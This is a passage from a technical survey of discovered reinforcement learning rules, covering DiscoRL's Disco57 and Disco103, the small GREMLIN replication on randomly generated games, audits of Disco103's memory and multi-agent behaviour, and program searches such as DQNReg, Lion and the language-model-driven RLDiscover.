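The agents keep learning under the revised rule until their lifetimes end, and then new agents replace them. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a report on a small independent run of the same procedure, gives DiscoRL's lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million environment steps. Because lifetimes vary in length, the population should usually include both beginners and experienced agents, and the rule has to work for both. Short-horizon bias remains, however, because each meta-gradient still covers only $K$ updates.

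### What people still designed

DiscoRL replaces most of the loss function of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The rest of the algorithm is still conventional:

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Targets for the policy and the undefined predictions | meta-network |
| Number of undefined predictions | people |
| Agent's network | people |
| Inputs to the meta-network | people |
| Value estimate and its loss | people |
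| Optimizer and its learning rate | people |
| Training environments | people |
| Outer objective, the agents' reward | people |

The PyTorch version's training program uses the rule alongside several standard techniques from hand-written reinforcement learning. It stores past experience in a buffer and makes 32 gradient steps for every new batch of play. It also limits the size of each gradient entry and maintains a second copy of the agent's network that slowly follows the first. The outer loop could adapt the rule to these techniques, which were not themselves products of the outer loop.

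Some of these choices also limit what the search could find. For example, the meta-network can give the 600 numbers any useful meaning, but it cannot take the screen as input or use a different optimizer.

### The tests of Disco57 and Disco103

The two rules differ in which environments served for discovery and which remained for testing transfer:

| Environments | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
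| Atari: 57 video games | discovery | discovery |
| ProcGen: 16 games with randomly generated levels | unseen | discovery |
| DMLab-30: 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds | unseen | discovery |
| Crafter: a survival game | unseen | unseen |
| NetHack: a dungeon game | unseen | unseen |
| Sokoban: a puzzle about pushing boxes | unseen | unseen |

Oh and colleagues call the tests of Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30 "zero-shot" because the rule's meta-parameters stayed fixed. The agents still learned each new task from scratch.

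Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms on some difficult benchmarks and was only competitive with them on others. Luo writes that Disco103 surpassed PPO and reached the best results on Atari and ProcGen. Luo and Li (2026) write more cautiously in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that the rule can match or surpass human-designed objectives on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter.

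Of these three benchmarks, only Crafter tests whether Disco103 transfers to new environments. The Atari and ProcGen tests used new agents, but the outer loop had already fitted the rule to those games. This advantage is partly fair, since researchers also developed many hand-written algorithms with Atari in mind. Still, a high Atari score shows mainly that the search succeeded on its own training tasks. Disco57's results on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are better evidence that a discovered rule can work in environments it wasn't trained on, because its outer loop had used only Atari games.

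Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL also worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents that had many more weights and trained on much more data than those used in discovery. This is stronger transfer than Learned Policy Gradient achieved on Atari.

Performance also improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. These causes cannot be separated by comparing Disco57 with Disco103 alone, because the 46 environments added for Disco103 all came from two new suites, which increased number and diversity together. Knowing how much each contributed matters to anyone planning another search, because adding more games of a familiar kind is much easier than finding new kinds of game.

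The comparison with hand-written rules relies on the DeepMind team's tests. Papers by Luo and by Luo and Li restate the benchmark claims, but their own experiments are much smaller and address other questions. DeepMind made this work possible by releasing the code and Disco103's meta-parameters under an open licence. In a simple independent check, the PyTorch version trained an agent to catch 99% of the falling balls in the small game Catch after 1,000 rounds of play and learning. This confirms that the released rule works outside DeepMind's software, though Catch is far easier than Atari.

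### The cost of discovery

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, or about 123,000 core-hours (168 core-months). Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, over twenty times as much by a crude count that ignores differences between chips. Few university groups could afford either amount of compute.

According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best reported version after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or roughly 34.2 billion steps across all 57 games. In DeepMind's published Atari tests, each new agent trained for 200 million steps. If the two counts use the same unit, discovery used only about three times as much experience per game as one ordinary training run. Each step took more computation, however, because the outer loop also had to calculate and store the values needed for the meta-gradients.

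At 20 to 200 million steps per lifetime, the search's 34.2 billion steps amount to roughly 171 to 1,710 full lifetimes, or 3 to 30 per game, which is surprisingly few for the rule to reach its final level. If the outer loop had received only one score per lifetime, it would have had at most 1,710 numbers with which to set several hundred thousand meta-parameters, far less information than meta-gradients provide.

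Users of the finished rule don't have to repeat the discovery process, but they still need to run the meta-network alongside the agent and collect experience for each new agent.

### GREMLIN: discovery on sixteen random games

Octave Gaspard, an independent researcher, ran DiscoRL's procedure with a far smaller budget and replaced human-designed games with randomly generated ones. The supply of such games is potentially unlimited, so if they worked as training environments, the search would no longer depend on how many games people have made.

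In a GREMLIN game, the state is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts exactly 128 steps. A neural network with fixed random weights takes the state, the action and sometimes a little noise, and proposes a new state $u_t$. The game moves part of the way towards it:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)s_t + \alpha u_t$$

Each game has its own $\alpha$ between 1/16 and 1, so some games change slowly and others quickly. Two further random networks determine the reward. The first, called the anchor, picks a preferred action for every state. The second, $f$, gives the next state a score between −1 and 1:

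$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{action differs from the anchor's}] + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Following the anchor is usually a good start but not always the best strategy. For example, suppose that ignoring it once incurs a penalty of 0.5 but raises $f$ by 0.4 at each of three steps. The net gain is $3 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.7$, so ignoring the anchor is better in this case.

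Many random games would be useless for training, for instance because always taking the same action works as well as any other strategy. Gaspard therefore trained two agents on each candidate game with Double DQN, a variant of DQN (deep Q-network). DQN is a hand-written algorithm that learns to estimate each action's expected return and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A game passed only if both agents reliably beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions.

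From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard chose the eight on which learning brought the largest gain, four on which Double DQN also beat the anchor, and four at random from the rest. Gaspard acknowledges that this selection may favour DQN in later comparisons.

Discovery started from a meta-network with random weights and used 32 parallel agents, each with two layers of 64 units. Agent lifetimes lasted 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 or 1 million steps, with shorter ones more frequent. Gaspard capped the norm of each agent's meta-gradient and applied Adam to each one separately before averaging. Because Adam's updates depend little on gradient scale, this kept games with large meta-gradients from dominating the rest.

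The run used 224.8 million steps of experience, around 150 times fewer than the 34.2 billion for Disco57, and took about 616 GPU-hours on eight shared graphics cards. Gaspard then froze the rule and trained new agents with it for 4 million steps each.

Agents did better under the trained rule than under the untrained one on all 26 test games, which were the 16 used in discovery, 4 other generated games and 6 designed by people. This is quite consistent evidence that discovery improved the rule, though it comes from a single discovery run. DQN still had a higher average score than agents using the trained rule on 25 of the 26 games.

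The rule scored slightly below DQN on the generated games. On a scale where random play is 0 and DQN is 1, it scored 0.97 on the eight games with the largest gains from learning, 0.98 on the four where Double DQN had beaten the anchor, and 0.88 on the four drawn at random. It scored 0.96 on the four generated games held out from discovery. Each result uses only two agents per game. The results suggest that the rule did not simply fit its sixteen training games, but all twenty games came from the same generator and passed the same screening.

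### Disco103 on six human-designed games

Gaspard also compared the rules on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, on LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft, and on four Atari games. Five agents per method trained for 4 million steps on each game. The average final scores were as follows, and higher is better:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
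| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

GREMLIN's averages don't show how widely results varied between agents. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than agents using the untrained rule. On Acrobot, its agents had learned almost nothing after 500,000 steps, but four of the five could reach the goal by the end.

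DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. Disco103's lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents, and on Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule. The conditions were very different from those of Disco103's discovery and published tests, so these results don't necessarily contradict DeepMind's claim that DiscoRL matches or beats the best hand-written algorithms, even though DQN is an old and fairly simple one.

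Gaspard's agents had only two layers of 64 units and received the 128 bytes of the game console's memory as input. DeepMind's Atari agents had large convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and received four screen images at a time. A network as small as Gaspard's may not be able to make good use of targets for 600 predictions. Disco103 was discovered using Atari games, but never with the console's memory as input.

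Training was also short, at 4 million steps, or a fifth of the shortest lifetime in Disco103's discovery. DeepMind's Atari tests lasted 200 million steps. That is 12.5 times as long as Gaspard's if the 200 million counts single frames, and 50 times as long if it counts the agent's decisions. A rule that makes agents learn useful predictions early on may raise their scores only later. Disco103's Qbert score rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 at the end, so its agents were probably still improving.

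The settings also differed. All agents trained with learned rules used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, while DQN's was 0.0003, and Gaspard notes that an unsuitable learning rate can make a good rule perform poorly. In the final evaluation, these agents sampled their actions from the policy, while DQN always took the action with the highest estimated value.

Disco103 did not reliably outperform DQN with a small network and a small budget. The comparison provides little evidence about how Disco103 performs on full-sized agents.

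GREMLIN may have fallen short of DQN on these games because its training games gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps, whereas an Atari episode can last up to 27,000 decisions with few rewards. The discovery run may also have been too short. Gaspard lacked the resources to vary the generator, the selection of games or the length of discovery, so the results do not show which matters most.

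### What carries over and what each loop is scored on

DiscoRL draws a clear line between what a single agent accumulates and what the search retains:

| Item | Kept during a lifetime | Kept for the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's weights and predictions | yes | no |
| Stored experience and optimizer averages | yes | no |
| State of the rule's lifetime network | yes | no |
| Meta-parameters | yes, with changes during discovery | yes |

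A new agent gets an improved rule but none of the skills of the agent it replaces. During discovery, the rule also changes within an agent's lifetime, so no agent trains under a single fixed rule. The rule's meta-parameters are frozen only after discovery ends. Even then, as Luo and Li point out, its recurrent state keeps changing, along with the agent's policy, stored experience and optimizer averages.

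GREMLIN's agents used 181.8 million steps for training, and the outer loop used another 43.0 million to measure their performance, a ratio of about 4.2 to 1. This ratio does not cleanly separate inner from outer learning, because the training steps also contributed to the meta-gradient. The number of agent updates between changes to the rule would measure the balance between the two loops more directly, but Gaspard does not state it. The average planned lifetime was about 253,000 steps, so the training steps equal roughly 700 lifetimes.

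The two loops also have different objectives. The outer loop changes the meta-parameters to increase the agents' reward. During an agent's lifetime, the inner loop updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to the meta-network's targets and to reduce the error of its value estimate. Reward affects the policy only through those targets. The two objectives agree if the targets are good, but this isn't guaranteed before the rule is trained. In GREMLIN's generated games, agents that followed the untrained rule's targets for 4 million steps ended within 0.01 of random play on the scale where DQN scores 1.

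## Tests of what finished rules contain and where they break

A reader can work out much of Adam's behaviour from its short formula, but not Disco103's, because Disco103 is a large neural network. Its benchmark scores are averages over the tasks chosen for testing, so they don't show what the rule computes or which change in a task would make it fail. Rules found as program code are usually easier to read, but to understand neural rules, researchers have to run experiments on the rules themselves.

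### Reverse engineering in 2020

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained one optimizer for each of four small tasks and examined how each one worked. The tasks were random linear regression problems, a two-variable test function with a curved valley (the Rosenbrock function), a small network that separates two crescents of points, and a network that classifies MNIST digits. Each optimizer was a recurrent network that ran separately for every weight and received only the gradient. All four had a lower average training loss than Adam and two other hand-written optimizers, even after the hand-written ones had been tuned by a search over 2,500 settings for each task.

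The first of their two tools plots the change in a weight against the gradient while the optimizer's internal state stays fixed. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and adapting the step size changes its slope.

The second tool looks for fixed points, which are internal states that stay the same as long as the gradient does. Near a fixed point, the recurrent network is almost linear, and a linear system splits into independent parts that each follow

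$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$. This is the equation for momentum. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient of 1 adds 1 to $v$ at once and still contributes 0.9 one step later and 0.81 after that. In the Rosenbrock optimizer, a single part of this kind produced the momentum. In some optimizers, $\beta$ exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and so did the performance.

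The plotted line also flattened for large gradients, so a single extreme gradient could not move a weight very far. This is a soft version of gradient clipping, a common safeguard. The flattening mattered for the Rosenbrock function, which produces some very large gradients, but hardly at all for linear regression.

On linear regression and MNIST, the optimizers had learned a step-size schedule, although they received no count of the steps. Their internal state starts away from its fixed point and drifts towards it even if every gradient is zero. This drift acts as a clock, and the step size changes as the state moves.

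A less familiar mechanism adapts the step size to the gradients. A run of large gradients moves the internal state into a region where the plotted line is flatter, so the steps become smaller. Adam has a similar effect, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider this mechanism new.

The MNIST optimizer also used smaller learning rates for biases than for connection weights, and larger ones in later layers. It received no information about layers, so it may have relied on differences in gradient size, though the evidence for this is only correlational.

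The study did not establish how all these mechanisms work together. Later optimizers such as VeLO and Celo2 also receive running averages of the gradient as inputs, so their networks don't need to learn momentum and may learn something quite different instead.

### What Disco's unlabelled predictions track

Oh and colleagues report that the DiscoRL predictions that had no assigned meaning came to identify upcoming events on moderate time scales, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how random the policy is. With four actions, it ranges from 0, when the policy always chooses the same action, to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, when it chooses each with equal probability.

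A conventional value function does not represent either kind of information separately. It adds up all future rewards, so one large reward and many small ones can have the same value. It also does not indicate how random the agent's later choices will be. The predictions therefore seem to contain information that people did not build into the rule.

According to Luo, this analysis used Disco57 and not Disco103. It also leaves open how the meta-network uses the information. In a September 2026 preprint, Luo tested whether Disco103 needs these predictions at all by switching off the losses that train them, while the policy and the value estimate continued to learn. The test used the falling-ball game Catch. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the results at the end of training were:

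| Grid | All losses | Without the prediction losses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.990 | 0.221 |

The predictions were essential on the larger grid but unnecessary on the small one. This doesn't prove that their content helps. The meta-network still received the untrained predictions as inputs, and it may have failed on the larger grid because those inputs were meaningless.

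### Zeroing, freezing and transplanting the memory

Most of Luo's preprint concerns the memory that Disco103's meta-network carries from one agent update to the next. Luo kept the meta-parameters fixed and changed only the memory, by resetting it to zero after every update, freezing it at some point in training, or copying it from another agent.

The main experiment multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the numbers that the rule has to process. Twelve agents trained under each condition:

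| Reward multiplier | Memory active | Memory zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a score of 0.8 counts as success, Disco103 worked over six powers of ten in reward size with its memory and three without it. The three it lost were all at the small end. The sixth is uncertain, because its score of 0.83 has a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.93, and a second batch of agents under the same condition averaged only 0.68.

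Even the narrower range is respectable, since A2C learned Catch well at the normal reward scale but failed when rewards were a thousand times larger or smaller. Adding PopArt, a hand-designed method for normalizing values, fixed the failure with large rewards but not with small ones.

Disco103 adjusts to reward size partly through its memory and partly through running averages of quantities such as the advantage. When Luo held the averages fixed and left the memory active, the range shrank from six powers of ten to four. On Catch, the reward scale accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the memory's final state, so the memory contains information about scale. An attempt to find which directions within the memory affect learning gave no clear result.

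The benefit also depends on the game. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, the range was three powers of ten with memory and two without. In MinAtar's Breakout, zeroing the memory did not change the range, and agents kept at least 80% of their normal performance at all five scales tested. In MinAtar's Freeway, agents with zeroed memory earned only about 1% as much as normal agents even when the rewards were unchanged, so the memory can matter for reasons other than reward scale.

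The memory accumulates much of its useful information early. Agents trained for 20,000 rounds on a 24-by-24 version of Catch ended at 0.974 with an active memory, 0.951 with a memory frozen after round 400, and 0.790 with a zeroed memory.

For the transplants, Luo trained donor agents for 400 rounds and copied their memories into new agents whose rewards were a thousand times smaller than normal. The copied memory either developed freely from then on or returned to its original state after every update:

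| Donor's rewards | Memory free to change | Memory held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale as the new agent's | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| A million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A memory from the wrong scale did much more harm when it could not change. The estimate of this extra harm is imprecise, at 0.39 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.86. When the new agent's rewards were a thousand times larger than normal, every kind of memory gave a score above 0.99.

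All of these results come from small games. Luo also tried full Atari Pong, but none of the 30 agents improved its score by as much as two points. After a million interactions, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros on a set of test observations. The audit therefore provides no evidence about the role of memory in full-sized Atari agents.

### A change of task and the replay buffer

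Luo also tested how quickly agents recover when a task changes, by swapping the left and right actions in Catch halfway through training, after 87,000 steps. Over the second half, Disco103's average score was 0.516 higher than DQN's, which looks like strong evidence that the discovered rule adapts better.

Both methods learn from a replay buffer of stored experience, however, and DQN's was much larger. It held 100,000 steps, so at the moment of the change it still contained everything from the old task. Old experience made up more than half of the buffer for the next 50,000 steps, and DQN kept learning from a world in which the controls worked the other way round. Disco103's buffer held only 28,672 steps and soon lost its outdated contents. Luo repeated the comparison with a DQN buffer of the same size, and with one that was emptied at the change. The table gives Disco103's average score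 minus DQN's, with results for a second kind of change in which the reward moved:

| DQN's buffer | Actions swapped | Reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.516 | +0.484 |
| 28,672 steps | −0.090 | +0.070 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | −0.315 | −0.090 |

With buffers of equal size, Disco103's advantage over DQN after the swap became a deficit. Most of the original difference came from the buffer size, which people chose, and very little from the learning rule. Disco103 still kept a small lead when the reward moved, and finished higher on that task, at 1.00 compared with 0.74 for DQN with the matched buffer.

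The rule's memory contributed little to the recovery. After the swap, agents whose memory had been frozen beforehand averaged 0.553, compared with 0.563 for normal agents.

Disco103 had no clear advantage in exploration either. In Deep Sea, it solved 12 of 15 runs when the reward took 12 correct moves to reach, while A2C and DQN each solved 11. When the reward took 16 moves, none of the three solved any.

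### Learning alongside a partner

DiscoRL's training environments had one learner each. In a November 2026 preprint, Luo and Li used Disco103 in cooperative tasks where a partner learns at the same time. The two preprints share an author, so the second is not an independent check on the first. It also uses small simulated environments. The main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

A rising team score can hide what each agent has learned, because the partner may be doing the work. Luo and Li therefore saved each agent and partner before and after training and tested all four combinations. If $J(F, P)$ is the return of agent $F$ with partner $P$, and 0 and $T$ mark the untrained and trained versions, the team's gain splits into

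$$J(F_T,P_T) - J(F_0,P_0) = \underbrace{J(F_T,P_0) - J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{agent alone}} + \underbrace{J(F_0,P_T) - J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{partner alone}} + \text{joint effect}$$

The joint effect is the gain that the agent and its partner achieve together beyond their separate gains. In a navigation task, a team whose main agent learned with Disco103 gained 1.066 after a short training run. The agent's own part was −0.119, meaning it did slightly worse with its original, untrained partner than before. The partner's own part and the joint effect made up the other 1.185. An untrained partner is an odd test of skill, but the agent did not improve with ten unfamiliar partners either.

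Hand-designed rules can also produce agents that do worse with unfamiliar partners. In a task where simulated robots shelter each other from wind, a team trained with MAPPO gained 1.464, but a MAPPO agent gained only 0.254 with unfamiliar partners. The corresponding gains for Disco103 were 1.448 and 0.799.

In navigation, the loss of skill disappeared with longer training. After about a million steps, Disco103 earned a higher return than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, 1.38 compared with 1.25. But return gives credit for partial success. With the same partners, Disco103's teams had all agents at their goals in only 46% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's.

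Disco103's better result with strangers came in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen:

| Method | Score with training partner | Score with unfamiliar partners | Change from untrained agent, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 2.81 | 9.96 | −3.38 |
| MAPPO | 18.49 | 2.99 | −9.81 |

Disco103 scored more than three times as much as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, but agents trained with either method were worse partners than untrained agents. Two of the ten unfamiliar partners followed a fixed script for cooking and delivering soup, and with them even an untrained agent's team scored about 64. These two partners account for nearly all of the untrained agents' average score, and for about 9.4 of Disco103's average of 9.96. The test therefore mostly measured how much an agent got in the way of the scripted partners. MAPPO's agents and their partners blocked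 each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

Luo and Li attribute the difference to MAPPO's rigid habits and Disco103's flexibility. Another possible reason is that Disco103's agents had barely learned the game and so had formed few habits. That cannot fully explain the difference, because agents trained with the learned optimizer OPEN scored only 0.10 with their own partners and still lost 6.61 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's advantage also nearly vanished when its training partner learned from separate experience, with a loss of 8.72 compared with 9.21 for MAPPO.

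### Claims about laws and self-improvement

Luo and Li present their findings as five "laws". The best-supported law concerns the wind task, where they varied how strongly one robot shelters the other, using six settings and twelve matched sets of runs. The stronger the shelter, the more Disco103 benefited, relative to MAPPO, from a partner that learned from their shared experience. The trend was steady and the statistics are sound, but the evidence comes from one simulator. The same benefit was close to zero in short navigation runs, and in a task where robots pass through a gap, it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

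Both preprints connect their results to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve the process that produces them. Luo's audit kept Disco103's meta-parameters fixed, so it did not test whether a rule can improve itself. Luo and Li did train 24 copies of the rule further on tasks with partners. In navigation, agents using the original rule gained 0.100 with unfamiliar partners when they trained on shared experience, while agents using the modified copies gained 0.039 or 0.011, depending on how the copies had been trained.

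## Searches over program code by evolution and by language models

Program search represents a learning rule as code or a formula, rather than as the weights of a neural network such as Disco103. The outer loop still trains networks or agents with each candidate rule, but changes the rule by editing a program. It starts with a population of programs, edits one that has scored well, for instance by replacing an operation or rewriting a function, and keeps the new version if it scores well enough.

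A program cannot change gradually from adding two numbers to taking the larger one, so a search over program code has no meta-gradient and relies on scoring candidate programs. But people can read the winning program, simplify it and copy it into other software.

### From AutoML-Zero to Lion

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested what a search using random edits could discover. Starting from empty programs, the search built whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent.

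*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) describes a narrower search for loss functions. Each candidate was a graph connecting inputs, such as rewards and predictions, through mathematical operations. An agent trained with a candidate had to solve CartPole, a balancing task, before the candidate was tried on anything harder, and the program skipped formulas equivalent to earlier ones. The population held about 300 candidates. Good losses appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days on ordinary processors.

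When the search started from DQN, it consistently found two variants. The simpler one, DQNReg, adds a penalty on the estimated value $Q$ of the chosen action. With $y$ for the bootstrapped target and $w$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

$$L = (y - Q)^2 + wQ$$

For a fixed target, this loss is lowest at $Q = y - w/2$, so the agent learns to estimate values slightly too low, which counteracts DQN's known tendency to overestimate them. DQNReg beat DQN, Double DQN and PPO on all four Atari games that Co-Reyes and Miao list, although the search had used only simple tasks without images. When the search started from random formulas instead, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard method of moving a value estimate towards a bootstrapped target.

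The best-known product of this kind of search is the optimizer Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved optimizer programs and then simplified the winner by hand. With $g_t$ for the gradient, $m_t$ for a running average of gradients, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, Lion's update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(\text{sign}(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

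The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Because the update uses only the sign of the blend, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay. If the running average for a weight is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2, the blend is $0.45 - 0.2 = 0.25$ and the weight goes down by $\eta$. If the new gradient were −5, the blend would be negative and the weight would go up. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. Chen and colleagues report that Google used Lion in production to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

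### Language models as the source of edits

Random edits work fairly well on short formulas but much less well on a full training program. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson point out that even a small change to such a program can break the connections between its parts, so most random variants would not run. Recent searches therefore use a language model to make the edits, as in the 2025 comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues. The model can also combine two parent programs into a new one.

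A language model's training data include research papers and published code, so its edits usually make sense and often contain ideas that have worked elsewhere. A search therefore needs far fewer candidates. RLDiscover, described below, uses 240 per task, compared with tens of thousands of mutations for DQNReg. But the training data also make it much harder to tell whether a good idea came from the search or from the literature.

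### How RLDiscover searches

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, start from working implementations of PPO, DQN and SAC. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a widely used hand-written algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, to guard against overestimation. RLDiscover divides each algorithm into five functions that the language model can rewrite:

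| Component | Standard SAC | Example of an evolved change |
|---|---|---|
| State encoding | clipped observations | compress large values with a logarithm |
| Value target | lower of the two critics' estimates | blend of the lower estimate and the average |
| Critic loss | squared error | a loss that limits the effect of large errors |
| Policy loss | expected value plus randomness | penalty when the two critics disagree |
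| Exploration bonus | none | extra reward for unfamiliar states |

The search begins with single edits. The language model rewrites one component in batches of ten variants, and RLDiscover chooses the component with the highest value of

$$\bar r_k + c_t \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average improvement from earlier batches on component $k$, $n_k$ is the number of those batches, $t$ is the number of batches so far, and $c_t$ is a factor that shrinks as the search goes on. After ten batches, the second term is 1.24 for a component with one batch and 0.62 for a component with four, so the search keeps returning to components that have had few batches. The search stops editing a component when several batches in a row improve it by less than 2%.

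RLDiscover then adds the best version of each component to one program, starting with the largest improvement, and leaves out any version that lowers the combined score. It uses the rest of the budget for joint edits, in which the language model may change several components at once. After each round, the system writes short notes on how the best programs differed from the others and includes them in the next prompt.

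Every candidate goes through up to three levels of evaluation. A seed fixes the randomness of a training run, so each seed produces a separate agent. The averages below come from SAC searches on six locomotion tasks:

| Level | Training steps | Seeds | Programs per search | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| L1 | 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| L2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

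The best program of each round moves up to L1, along with any other program that beats the L0 score of the current L1 leader. The five best programs at L1 move up to L2.

Fully evaluating all 230 programs would take about 1,330 GPU-hours instead of 87, a difference that Li and colleagues describe as a 15-fold saving. But a researcher with 87 GPU-hours would more likely test fewer programs. Li and colleagues also tried this approach, using a simpler search that gave every program the full L2 evaluation and therefore covered only 13 SAC programs. On four SAC tasks, RLDiscover reached an average normalized score of 0.784, compared with 0.700 for the simpler search. However, the simpler search scored higher on both PPO tasks, and the difference across all eight tested pairs was not statistically significant.

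Short screening runs also reintroduce a form of short-horizon bias. L0 covers only a twentieth of full training, so it favours programs that learn quickly at first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can discard slow starters that would have done better in the end.

### RLDiscover's gains over weak and strong code

RLDiscover improved the average return on all 26 pairs of task and algorithm. Each average usually comes from only three trained agents. The gains depended heavily on the starting code:

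| Starting code | Tasks | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own SAC | 17 | 39.8% |
| The team's own PPO | 5 | 83.6% |
| The team's own DQN | 4 | 32.1% |
| Open-source SAC | 9 | 2.6% |

The open-source tests are a second set of searches and do not count towards the 26. They also cover only the nine locomotion tasks, so 2.6% and 39.8% are not quite comparable. On those nine tasks, the median gain over the team's own SAC was 20.1%, which still leaves a large difference.

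On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the team's own SAC scored 5,094 and the evolved version scored 9,054, a gain of 78%. Unmodified open-source SAC scored 11,002 with the same network size and settings. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from the team's own code scored below the open-source code. Much of the improvement therefore made up for a weak starting implementation.

Stronger code leaves less room for improvement, and open-source SAC already scored 968 out of a possible 1,000 on one walking task. But six of the nine gains over open-source code were smaller than the combined variation between seeds. All nine went in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, though RLDiscover had picked each winner from five finalists on the same three seeds. The clearest practical gain was 27.3%, on the four-legged Ant robot.

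The largest improvements are also the least reliable. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it, the average return rose from 6.8 to 964.7, but only one of the three agents learned the task. Their individual scores were 2,887.3, 3.9 and 2.9.

In these robot-arm tasks, the winning programs also calculate distances between the gripper, the object and the goal, and give the agent extra reward for progress. A rule such as DiscoRL cannot include such task-specific knowledge in its updates because it never receives the observation.

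Li and colleagues tested whether four winning SAC programs transferred to other locomotion tasks. Three beat the team's own SAC on six or seven of eight unfamiliar tasks. The fourth won on only two, probably because it switched behaviour at fixed step numbers instead of at fractions of the training run. The team's own SAC was again a weak baseline. On a running task, the program that transferred best raised the score from 0.30 to 0.62, but unmodified open-source SAC scored 0.71.

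The team has not yet released the code or named the language model, so nobody else can repeat the searches.

### Complete update rules without the usual mechanisms

RLDiscover edits parts of known algorithms. In March 2026, Sygkounas and colleagues instead let language models write the complete update rule and banned the mechanisms that most hand-written rules share: separate actors and critics, bootstrapped targets and temporal-difference errors. Only the policy network, the optimizer and the outer training program stayed fixed.

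Two searches used GPT-5.2 and two used Claude 4.5 Opus. In 65% of cases the model rewrote one coherent part of a rule, and otherwise it combined two parent rules. Selection of the second parent favoured high scores and code that differed from the first parent's, since near-identical parents produce near-identical offspring. Each candidate trained on five tasks with five seeds, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 chips.

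Only GPT-5.2 produced competitive rules. Its two winners train a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD, the first of them in the paper, trains the policy to imitate those plans. The average best returns on some of the tasks were:

| Task | Used in the search | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | yes | −128 | not applicable | −106 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 |
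| Swimmer | no | 95 | 88 | 248 |
| Walker2d | no | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 |
| Reacher | no | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 |

Higher scores are better on every task. Of the five tasks not used in the search, CG-FPD was clearly best only on Swimmer. Still, the rule can learn all these tasks to some degree without a value function, which is notable.

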